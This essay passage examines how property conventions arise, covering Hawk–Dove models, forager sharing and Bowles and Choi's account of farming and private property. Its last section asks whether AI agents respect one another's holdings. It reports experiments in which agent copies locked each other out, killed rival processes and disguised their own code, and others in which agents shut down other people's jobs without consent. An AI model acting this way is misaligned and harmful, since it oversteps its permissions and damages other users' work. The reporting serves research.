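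Farming concentrates food on far less land. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite a sample of foragers who used about 60 square kilometres for every five people. One hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed. A field is therefore much easier to watch than a foraging range. Similarly, players in the virtual world could be first to a patch of food but not to food that was everywhere. Communal land rights are more common where fields must lie fallow for a long time, because an unused field is hard to protect.

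### Giving way to those who ask

The meat of a dead antelope is also concentrated in one place, so defensibility alone doesn't explain why hunters give it up. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones suggested an explanation he called tolerated theft, in which a hunter with more meat than he can eat lets others take some because the surplus isn't worth a fight.

Suppose a hunter has four portions, and that anyone who starts with nothing values the first at 6, the second at 4, the third at 2 and the fourth at 1. A hungry neighbour demands two portions, which are worth 10 to him. The hunter would lose only his third and fourth, worth 3. If losing a fight has a payoff of −8, the neighbour expects (10 − 8)/2 = 1 from attacking a hunter who resists, while the hunter expects (3 − 8)/2 = −2.5 from resisting, so the hunter should give way. The argument that owners win because they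 have more to lose favours the intruder here, because he has more to gain. This reasoning also fits Hartley's observation that foragers usually keep low-value foods within the immediate family.

In the 1990s the anthropologist Nicolas Peterson developed a broader idea, demand sharing, in which people ask for things and the holder finds it hard to refuse, whether or not he fears a fight. This can apply to a spare knife as well as to meat, which may be why the isolated Hadza showed so little attachment to what they held in the trading experiments. Sharing also protects people against bad luck and injury, which *The economics of early inequality* lists as one of several reasons for equality among mobile foragers.

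Hartley's own model has three strategies. Demanders take food from others and fight if necessary, Resisters get food and defend it, and Transferrers get food but surrender it on demand. Suppose food adds 4 to a player's payoff, getting it subtracts 1, and each side wins half the fights. A Resister who meets a Demander nets 0.5 if a fight subtracts 0.5 from each side's payoff, but −1 if it subtracts 2. A Transferrer who gets back 1.2, perhaps because a well-fed companion helps to defend the group, nets 0.2. Hartley argues that better hunting weapons made fights more dangerous and so favoured giving food away.

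This looks similar to Anti-Bourgeois, except that the holder benefits from yielding. But dangerous weapons should deter Demanders too. When the penalty for fighting is 2, a Demander who meets a Resister nets 0, while someone who gets his own food and keeps it nets 3. So the danger of fighting can't by itself explain why the holder, rather than the Demander, should yield.

### Bowles and Choi's model

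The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi treat sharing as a rule that people enforce against those who refuse. They illustrate its effect on farming with two Batek men in Malaysia, who found cultivated rice nearby and planted some in their group's territory. Other Batek harvested it, and the two men felt obliged to share the crop with everyone and gave up farming.

Farming also seems to have offered the first farmers little gain in food. Bowles compared 15 crops, grown roughly as the first farmers would have grown them, with the wild foods of five foraging populations. On average, an hour of farming yielded 63% as many calories as an hour of foraging. The comparison is indirect because it relies on recent foragers and farmers, but it makes the usual explanation, that people farmed because it fed them better, much less convincing.

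In the 2019 model, people meet in pairs. Each has obtained some food, and the two play a Hawk–Dove game over each person's food in turn. There are two types:

- A Bourgeois defends his own food and normally leaves the other person's alone.
- A Civic shares equally with anyone who shares, but fights anyone known for refusing.

With V = 4 and C = 10, and no doubt about who possesses what, the total payoffs from the two games are:

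| Payoff to the person on the left | Against a Civic | Against a Bourgeois |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civic | 4 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −3 | 4 |

Two Civics each get half of the other's food, and two Bourgeois each keep their own. When a Civic meets a Bourgeois, they fight over the Bourgeois's food and each loses 3 on average, while the Civic keeps all of his own. A lone Bourgeois among Civics does badly. Respecting possession is the better strategy only if more than 70% of the group already do it, so both sharing and private property are stable.

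Possession of wild food is often ambiguous, such as when two people are following the same animal. Bowles and Choi assume that a Bourgeois contests the other person's food with probability m, and that each then has an even chance of winning the fight. With these payoffs, the share of Bourgeois needed rises to 70% + 30% × m. If 40% of claims to wild food are contested, the needed share is 82%.

### Why farming and private property need each other

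Now suppose a farmer harvests 4, the same as a forager gets, but first had to set aside 1 as seed. In a sharing group, both give away half of what they get. The forager is left with 2 and the farmer with only 1 after subtracting the seed, so everyone does better by foraging.

Bowles and Choi assume that people dispute possession of crops less often than possession of wild food. Suppose they dispute it 10% of the time for crops and 40% of the time for wild food. In a group where everyone is Bourgeois, a forager's own food then brings him an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A farmer's crop brings him 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 2.3, even though he produces only 3 after subtracting seed, compared with the forager's 4. Farming becomes worthwhile once about 48% of the group are Bourgeois. Because farmers have fewer disputes, private property can sustain itself among them when 73% of the group are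 Bourgeois, compared with 82% among foragers.

If everyone starts out sharing and foraging, the outcome depends on how many people happen to try the Bourgeois strategy at once:

| Share who try it | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Below 48% | Farming doesn't pay, and sharing returns |
| 48% to 73% | Farming pays at first, but sharing returns and people abandon it |
| 73% to 82% | Farming pays and, if it catches on quickly enough, private property spreads with it |
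| Above 82% | Private property can spread even among foragers, and farming follows |

Bowles and Choi think the second row may describe Ohalo II, a site where settled foragers cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. With these numbers, farming would never be worthwhile if crops reduced the rate of disputes by less than about 14 percentage points.

In Bowles and Choi's model, farming reduces conflict only among people who already insist on keeping what they get, which qualifies their description of private property as a way of reducing conflict. A group of Civics has no fights, and its members average 4. Bourgeois foragers average 0 because of their disputes, and Bourgeois farmers average 2. Whenever farming is the less productive technology, the whole move from shared foraging to private farming leaves people worse off. This is at least consistent with skeletal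 evidence that health and height declined in many places where farming began.

The assumption about disputes is also open to doubt. A barley field has a clearer owner than a herd of gazelles, but a full granary is a better target for thieves. The Conversation's *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups* lists defending resources among the things farming made harder.

### How rare would the transition be?

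In practice, only small groups can cross the threshold by chance. Suppose each member of a sharing group has a 10% chance of trying the Bourgeois strategy in any round of decisions. (In the actual model, the chance is lower when trying the strategy would reduce the member's payoff more.) With the 82% threshold, all members of a group of five must try it at once, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If a more settled life reduced disputes over wild food to 10%, four of the five would be enough, and the probability would be about 1 in 2,200. For a group of 100, the probability would still be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

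Farming arose independently in perhaps a dozen places at most, and Bowles and Choi count this rarity in their favour. But they accept that the switch would take far too long to happen by chance in villages of a hundred families, like some in southwest Asia. People there may have discussed the change and made it together. This is plausible, but if a village could agree to switch, the need for a large minimum number of Bourgeois players would no longer explain why so few places switched.

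Their earlier paper, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), simulated many groups, whose members included Civics, Bourgeois and Sharers, who always shared and never punished. People occasionally changed their behaviour or moved to another group. Groups also came into conflict, and the winners' way of life could spread. The yield from farming varied with the climate, which Bowles and Choi estimated from ice-core data at 20-year intervals. Farming evolved only in groups that recognised private property, according to NPR's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), and the transition required an unusual combination of conditions.

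In Bowles and Choi's simulations, farming and private property emerged at about the time farming appears in the archaeological record. The climate became warmer and steadier around 11,700 years ago, and Bowles and Choi date the first domesticated crops to about 11,500 years ago in southwest Asia, 10,000 in Peru, 9,000 in Mexico and 8,000 in China. The match is encouraging, but it partly reflects the model's inputs, which included the same change in climate. That change can't explain why farming in the eastern United States began only 5,000 years ago.

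Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, rebuilt Bowles and Choi's simulation and tried 12 million combinations of 11 settings to find which ones led to most people farming by 9,000 years ago. Property rights mattered, as Bowles and Choi had argued, and farming could emerge even when it yielded less than foraging. Farming was more likely to emerge if groups had only four to six members, who experimented with new behaviour only occasionally.

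However, *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* (2015) reports that the probability of conflict between groups had no clear effect on the adoption of farming, so competition between groups may add little to the explanation. How easily people could contest wild food also mattered little, which fits poorly with the 2019 model, where the difference between wild food and crops makes farming worthwhile. Gallagher and her colleagues searched for settings that produced farming, so their results show which conditions lead to farming in the model rather than which conditions existed at the time.

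### Granaries between the houses

The oldest known granaries are at Dhra', near the Dead Sea in Jordan. Kuijt and Finlayson, in *Evidence for food storage and predomestication granaries 11,000 years ago*, date them to between 11,300 and 11,175 years ago. Their raised floors let air circulate and kept rodents out. The Los Angeles Times' *Oldest known granaries found near Dead Sea* reports four granaries among ten buildings in a village that lasted about a century.

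People at Dhra' stored wild cereals about a thousand years before anyone is known to have grown domesticated plants there, according to Science News' *Ancient granaries preceded the Agricultural Revolution*. Whether this means storage came before farming depends on what counts as farming. Kuijt and Finlayson think their find supports the view that people were already cultivating wild cereals. If Bowles and Choi's date of 11,500 years ago is right, domesticated crops also already existed elsewhere in the region.

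The granaries stood between the houses, which The Wilson Quarterly's *From Foraging to Farming* takes to mean that the villagers owned the grain communally. It adds that storage moved into people's homes over the next 1,500 years. Other early sites fit this sequence. *Towards a Socio-Economic Model for Southwest Asian Cereal Domestication* lists storage pits outside the houses at Çayönü in Anatolia and dense cereal remains in communal buildings at Jerf el Ahmar and Tell 'Abr III. At Çatalhöyük, also in Anatolia, people 9,000 years ago kept farmed food in hard-to-reach parts of the house but displayed the remains of successful hunts where visitors could see them. Bowles and Choi suggest that these households shared their meat but not their grain.

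If this reading is right, people stored and probably cultivated cereals for centuries under communal ownership. This would count against the claim that farming needed private property, unless the village itself counts as the owner. A village that shared its grain could still keep outsiders from taking it, though a lazy member could live off the others' work. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi's lecture slides from 2018, quotes the anthropologist Robert Bettinger's view that storage among Native Californians first required people to accept stored food as private or family property. Dhra' suggests that storage didn't require this everywhere.

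A granary's location is weak evidence of who owned it. Four families could each have had their own granary outside, just as the Yorkshire villagers owned piles of driftwood on an open shore. A family with grain in its back room might have had to feed any neighbour who asked. Speaking to NPR, Kuijt asked whether such property belonged to one person, to a couple and their children, or to the village.

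### Owners who didn't farm

Foragers sometimes had extensive private property. Before European contact, people in parts of California owned stored goods, ocean-going boats and fishing gear, and used beads as currency. They didn't farm. At Huaca Prieta on the Peruvian coast, people fished with nets and floats before they added lima beans and avocados to their diet. Bowles and Choi think it likely that individuals or families owned the gear and later applied the same rules to crops. They also describe a site in Russia where private storage followed public storage at least 7,000 years before farming.

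These cases support economic defensibility over any explanation that begins with farming. A good fishing site or a store of acorns is worth defending for the same reasons as a field. The cases also helped change Bowles and Choi's minds. In 2002 they thought new technology had led to private property, and in 2013 they thought the two had evolved together. By 2019 they believed private property had usually come first, among settled foragers with rich local resources.

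The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that property rights emerge when new technology or markets make them worth enforcing. His main example was the fur trade in northeastern America. When people hunted beavers only for their own use, overhunting did little damage. Once Europeans bought the furs, each hunter had a reason to take more animals before others did, and families began to claim hunting grounds. Suppose exclusive control of a ground gains a family 1 a year before the trade and 5 afterwards, and keeping others out takes effort worth 3 a year. The claim is then worthwhile only after the trade begins.

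Demsetz explains when people would benefit from private property, but not how they would come to adopt it. In Bowles and Choi's model, the first person to keep his food to himself gets −3 instead of the 4 he would have got by sharing, even if everyone would be better off under the new rule. But Demsetz can easily account for California, since his argument depends on the value of the resource and doesn't require farming.

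Hartley doubts that farming required individual ownership of land. The groups usually cited as having sharing rules that prevented farming, including the Batek, are mobile, get much of their food by hunting, and actively maintain those rules. People who do a little farming tend to have egalitarian customs much like those of foragers, and the Natchez of North America managed their whole crop together and shared it. Hartley thinks settled life instead let powerful people command what others produced.

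More recent evidence makes powerful elites an unlikely explanation for early farming. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, found that high wealth inequality among foragers and farmers in Neolithic western Eurasia was rare and short-lived. Large differences did not become lasting until some four thousand years after farming began. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, which estimates wealth from house sizes, also describes a long period of equality. Families could still have owned their grain, since private property doesn't lead to great inequality where land is plentiful and everyone has to work their own.

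*The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* offers another explanation that doesn't require farming to be more productive. It proposes that as groups grew, because of rising population or the threat of raids, their members quarrelled more over how to divide food, and that farming let them live together while each controlled more of his own supply. Bowles and Choi point out that population was stable or falling before farming began in several regions, which counts against population growth as the trigger but not against raids.

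### Finds that would separate the accounts

If private property came first, archaeologists should find family stores before any sign of cultivation, and more often at sites that later took up farming than at similar sites that didn't. If farming and private property developed together, both should become more common over the same period. Many centuries of cultivation with only communal stores would count against both hypotheses. Goring-Morris and Belfer-Cohen (2020), in *The PPNB in the Southern Levant*, describe a shift to food production that took more than 10,000 years, so there should be many intermediate stages to examine.

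Demsetz's argument and economic defensibility predict private stores wherever food became valuable and concentrated, whether it was barley, acorns or salmon. The best evidence for this prediction would be a reversal, such as a fishing village that gave up private stores when the fish declined and went back to them when the fish returned. If private property is a self-sustaining convention, as in Bowles and Choi's model, people should often have kept it while the fish were scarce.

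To find out who owned the grain at a site like Dhra', researchers could study the weed seeds mixed in with it, which differ from field to field. If each granary held weeds from a different field, and those weeds also turned up beside the hearth of only one house, each granary probably belonged to one family, even though it stood outside. If every granary and hearth had the same mixture of weeds, the villagers were probably pooling their harvest.

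## Whether artificial learning agents would respect each other's holdings

Foragers who hand over meat on demand show that a stable rule about holdings can favour the person who doesn't have them. Whether holdings will be respected is now a question for software too. Agents built on language models write code in shared projects, spend from shared budgets and book from shared calendars, often on behalf of different people. Bourgeois is stable once most others follow it, and it requires only that players do more of whatever works, even if they feel no goodwill. One might therefore expect agents with different makers and goals to end up respecting each other's holdings.

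### The argument from boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch comes close to arguing for this. His essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a vast range of civilisations that can't communicate. Each must say whether stealing is good or bad, and each wants to give the most common answer. They are like two people who have agreed to meet in Paris without naming a place, and both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects the other to think of it.

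Critch argues that different civilisations would settle on the view that stealing is bad. Any being that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it left them, and a society that praised stealing would devote much of its effort to guarding things. This argument is short enough for very different minds to find, while the case for stealing depends on contrived assumptions. Each civilisation can see this and expect the others to see it too.

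But much depends on what counts as stealing. Critch defines it as crossing another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about control and possession. In an Anti-Bourgeois population, everyone expects the intruder to take over, so an owner who refused to leave would upset expectations and a takeover would not. The argument therefore supports having some settled rule, as the Hawk–Dove game does, but it doesn't clearly support the rule that favours owners. Critch could reply that nobody can plan if holdings keep changing hands. That is the infinite regress again, and its force depends on how much an agent loses by moving and how often the same rivals meet.

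In the comments on *Schelling goodness and shared morality as a goal*, a reader objected that the question of whether stealing is good or bad lumps together stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. If these were asked about separately, the most natural answers might be "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Critch anticipates something like this in the essay. He replies that a group that condemns stealing only from its own members already accepts the norm internally and could recognise the wider version, though it might not follow it.

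In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that very different civilisations could probably agree on a norm of respecting boundaries, but he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey it.

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) uses boundaries for a different purpose, to analyze bargaining. Theories of bargaining usually assume that each side has a fixed fallback, the payoff it gets if the talks fail. Critch points out that a fallback is fixed only if something protects it, as the walls of a house and the customs around privacy protect a person who goes home after an argument. This explains why agents would benefit from secure holdings, but not how the holdings become secure.

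Another forum post, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms*, tries to explain that with an example from poker. Some players trick others into revealing information, for instance by pretending to match a bet. Honest players can leave for a table where nobody does this, so honest tables should flourish. The post compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating, although each could gain in any one round by cheating. On this view, being able to choose one's partners rewards respect for boundaries, but in the Hawk–Dove game it can do the opposite.

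### Learners that choose whom to visit

Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents that learn only from their own payoffs. In every round, each agent visits one other agent and plays a Hawk–Dove game with it, so an agent may host many visitors or none. Each agent learns separately how to behave as a host, how to behave as a visitor and whom to visit.

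The learning rule gives each option a weight, and the agent picks options in proportion to their weights. After each encounter, all the weights shrink slightly, and the weight of the chosen option grows by the payoff. In one of the examples, a Hawk gets 1 against a Dove, two Doves get 0.6 each, a Dove gets 0.2 against a Hawk, and two Hawks get nothing. Suppose a new host has a weight of 1 for each action, plays Dove and meets a Hawk. With shrinkage of 1%, its weight for Dove becomes 0.99 + 0.2 = 1.19 and its weight for Hawk becomes 0.99, so its chance of playing Dove rises from 50% to about 55%. Giving way has made it more likely to give way again, even though it got less than the Hawk. If it had played Hawk instead, it would have got 0 and its chance of playing Dove would have stayed at 50%.

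When agents visited each other at random and hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois emerged about equally often. When agents could learn whom to visit, Anti-Bourgeois was by far the most common result. This was true across almost the whole range of possible payoffs and in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents. Bourgeois was more common only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

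By chance, one host yields slightly more often than the rest. Its visitors do well, so they come back and learn to play Hawk there, and each visit reinforces the host's habit of yielding. Eventually, a few such hosts attract most of the visitors. When one of these popular hosts visits another, it learns to play Hawk as a visitor while still yielding as a host, which is the Anti-Bourgeois strategy. The rest of the population soon learns the same rule. A small rate of random choices helps the strategy spread by bringing the popular hosts into contact.

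Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is common because holding a territory is valuable in itself, not because a convention prevents fights. They also point out that their model is limited because it never evicts a host who gives way in a contest, who is still a host in the next round.

A second limit seems at least as important. In this model, a host that nobody visits gets nothing, so a reputation for fighting has no value. A real owner benefits from being left alone, as the aggressive owners did in Hinsch and Komdeur's simulations. The result may therefore apply to an agent that sells a service and earns only when others come to it, rather than to one guarding a budget, which is better off without visitors.

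Even without a choice of partners, learners may fail to agree. In *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game* (De Beule, 2012), agents used a similar learning rule and knew only whether they were "first" or "second" in each contest. When the population stayed the same, they didn't always arrive at a shared convention, because each agent explored less as it gained experience and some became fixed in different habits. When new learners regularly replaced old ones, a shared convention did emerge, and it could be either Bourgeois or its opposite. Language models that stop learning after release could get stuck in the same way, although new versions might have the same effect as new learners.

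### Two groups with opposite rules

Suppose one company trains its agents together until they all follow Bourgeois, another company's agents all come to follow Anti-Bourgeois, and the two groups then start to meet. With V = 4 and C = 10, agents in both groups average 2 among themselves.

| Who holds the resource | Owner plays | Intruder plays | Average payoff to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Bourgeois agent | Hawk | Hawk | −3 |
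| The Anti-Bourgeois agent | Dove | Dove | 2 |

If each is the owner half the time, both average −0.5. Neither company could have found this problem by testing only its own agents. Selten's theorem doesn't rule out either rule, since it requires only that a stable rule be definite, and both are.

An agent that meets the other group in a fraction x of its encounters averages 2 − 2.5x. When x is above 0.32, both groups do worse than the 1.2 they would get by ignoring ownership and playing Hawk 40% of the time. Two groups of equal size that mix freely average 0.75.

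If the agents keep learning and can't tell the groups apart, the more common rule will spread, as it does in the basic model. Whether owners or intruders win would then depend on which company had sold more agents.

If the agents can tell the groups apart, the first company's agents could always play Hawk against the second's, while the second's always play Dove. Neither group would have a reason to change, since each action is the best reply to the other, even though the second group would never keep anything that the first group wanted. Oprea's students reached much the same arrangement without seeing who belonged to which group. This pattern might break down if the second group's agents had so little left to lose that they became Grafen's desperados.

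Agents may well be able to see who made their opponents. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents run software tests on a shared machine, and the names of both models appear in the workspace. One agent has 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its own six batches of tests. The other has no capacity and needs 12,000 units to run its twelve much smaller batches. The first agent can give some of its capacity away. If the experimenters gave the second agent a command for taking capacity, they could see whether agents respect the holdings of some models more than others.

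In theory, then, learning agents that mix freely will often come to agree on some rule, but the rule need not protect owners.

### Do the model's conditions hold for software?

The Bourgeois strategy is stable only if the harm from losing a fight outweighs the value of the prize. Butterflies may risk a torn wing, but a program can often shut down a rival with one command, and the rival's user can start it again. When losing does so little harm, the theory predicts that agents will fight over holdings rather than respect them.

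*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a conflict of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. They soon assumed their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

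Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, letting the agents continue for four hours. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Newer models can therefore be much better at ending a fight, but they didn't do it by deferring to whoever had got there first. In a typical truce, the agents removed their hostile code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their claim to the program.

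Bourgeois could hardly have settled this dispute, because each agent's orders made it the rightful user of the program. They were like Gilbert's two butterflies, which had both occupied the same hilltop. Some agents also had administrator rights and could quickly lock the others out, and the threat of a damaging fight doesn't protect an owner who can't respond in time. The Mythos models often locked others out before settling the conflict peacefully.

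Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, analyses when it is rational to follow a signal, such as a traffic light, in the game of chicken, which has the same structure as Hawk–Dove. The two players' signals must match closely enough, so an ownership convention fails if agents disagree too much about their roles. With V = 4 and C = 10, an agent that takes itself to be the owner should fight only if there is at least a 60% chance that the other will yield, and one that takes itself to be the intruder should yield only if there is at least a 40% chance that the other will fight.

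Software can do much better than this. A shared record can show which agent opened a file first, and a lock can keep the others out. But somebody has to provide the record, and the agents have to read it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services. To complete as many jobs as possible, they had to split up, but they had identical instructions and couldn't see each other's choices. When all of them acted on the same good news about one service, they left the other idle, since they had no way to tell which of them should use it.

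Agents may also overlook information they have received. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several people with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of the team runs, depending on the model, some agent made a change that went against that request.

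Some of this apparent disregard for what belongs to others was poor communication. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it appeared in the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it did appear there, the group honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. The researchers then reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the model Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with about 46% without the block.

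### Whose jobs do agents shut down?

Another setting in Paliskara and colleagues comes closer to testing respect for holdings. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent that ran jobs overnight on a shared budget too small for all the jobs. Each running job clearly belonged to somebody, but the tools let any agent shrink it or shut it down.

| Model | How often agents shut down or shrank others' jobs without consent |
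| --- | --- |
| GPT and Qwen models | Often 3.9 to 7.1 times per run |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 times per run |
| Claude Opus 5 | Never |

An agent that shut down someone else's job risked very little, so the Hawk–Dove game would predict many attacks, and the Claude models' restraint needs explaining. All the models had the same tools and faced much the same scenarios, so the difference between the Claude models and the others probably comes from how their makers trained them. These results call for caution because a Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against those of people.

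Despite their restraint, Opus 5 teams completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% when one Opus 5 agent served everyone. Runs in which agents interfered with each other's jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, presumably because some of the jobs they stopped were less important. Respecting whoever started first can waste a budget, just as respecting the first possessor can leave land with someone who uses it poorly.

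The same trade-off may appear in a third setting, a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient in time, an agent had to rebook another patient's routine appointment. Opus 5's team agents usually managed this, but sometimes they held back. Among the urgent patients who missed their deadline, the agents had booked between 57% and 75% for a later day. This could reflect respect for the patient who already held the slot, or just a reluctance to disrupt a calendar. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit and act on everything they heard, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

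Opus 5 left other people's jobs alone, but it usually moved their routine appointments when an urgent patient needed a slot, and it often changed their food orders. A general rule of respecting possession would not produce this pattern by itself. An agent's behavior seems to depend on whether it knows about the other person's claim and how it understands its task.

An example from software development fits the theory better. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a game together. When agents using the older models changed the same files, they often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to files they had written themselves, and more of their work made it into the game. It was fairly clear which agent held which file, and a clash wasted work on both sides. But the agents may simply have been dividing up the work, and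 agents using Sonnet 5 shared files without the same trouble.

None of these experiments shows a convention developing, because that would require agents to learn from many encounters. An agent doesn't usually remember previous runs, so it can't discover through experience that owners fight back. It may work this out by reasoning or have picked up a rule during training.

### Does human text supply the rule?

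Language models learn from human writing, most of which takes ownership for granted. This suggests a better version of the original inference. Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois are both stable, but training on human text might lead most agents to start out respecting owners, and the convention could then sustain itself. This would work only where a fight would do more harm than the prize is worth and the other conditions hold. It would also work only for agents that had learned from similar text, so it gives no reason to expect the same of agents as different from one another as those Critch imagines.

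A shared starting point can help language models coordinate. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of models develop conventions without central direction. Critics replied that the models might only be reproducing a famous experiment from their training data. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf looked more closely at how such conventions form by pairing 24 agents at random and having each propose one of ten names to try to match its partner. Groups seemed to reach agreement without negotiation.

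This happened because the agents already favoured the same names, partly from seeing the list in the same order. When each agent got the list in its own random order, groups using seven of the eight models still reached agreement, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Groups using the eighth model no longer agreed reliably. If agents also start with the same preference about ownership, they could appear to invent a convention that they all already favoured.

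In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide 100 points among the rival claimants in 42 ownership disputes. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.698, almost the same as the 0.700 between two people. Models were more similar to each other, at 0.829. This similarity between models should help artificial agents agree on who the owner is, which the ownership convention requires.

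But the models also divided ownership more evenly than people did. In one dispute, somebody uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People's answers centred on giving all 100 points to the person who took it. The models' answers formed two groups, one centred on 70 points for that person and the other on 40. An even division may be a good way to avoid a fight over something that agents can share, but if only one of them can use it at a time, it leaves both with a reason to think of themselves as the owner.

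These are judgments about other people's disputes, and an agent might not act on them when its own task is at stake. The agents that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment could presumably have explained why sabotage is wrong. Anthropic concludes that models have inherited the content of human norms, but not necessarily the disposition to follow them.

### An experiment to find out

A Hawk–Dove game could show whether agents start out following the ownership rule. Two language-model agents would compete for time on a computer that one of them was already using, and the instructions would avoid words such as "owner" and "steal". The experimenter would also need to vary the order in which the two actions were listed. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, swapping that order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

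With V = 4 and C = 10, respect for the current user wouldn't reveal much, because either habit or careful reasoning could produce it. With V = 12 and C = 10, an intruder does better by attacking, whatever the owner does. If intruders still yielded, they would be following a habit rather than the payoffs. If they respected owners in the first game and attacked in the second, they would be responding to the payoffs, though they might still have needed human text to know which of the two stable rules to expect.

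Researchers could compare language models with agents that learn the first game without any human text. If these agents met at random, about half of their populations should settle on each rule. If nearly all populations of language models favoured owners, human text would be the most likely reason. To confirm this, researchers could train small language models on two sets of stories that differ only in who keeps the disputed thing at the end. If the models trained on the stories where newcomers keep it went on to play Anti-Bourgeois, the ownership rule would have come from the text.
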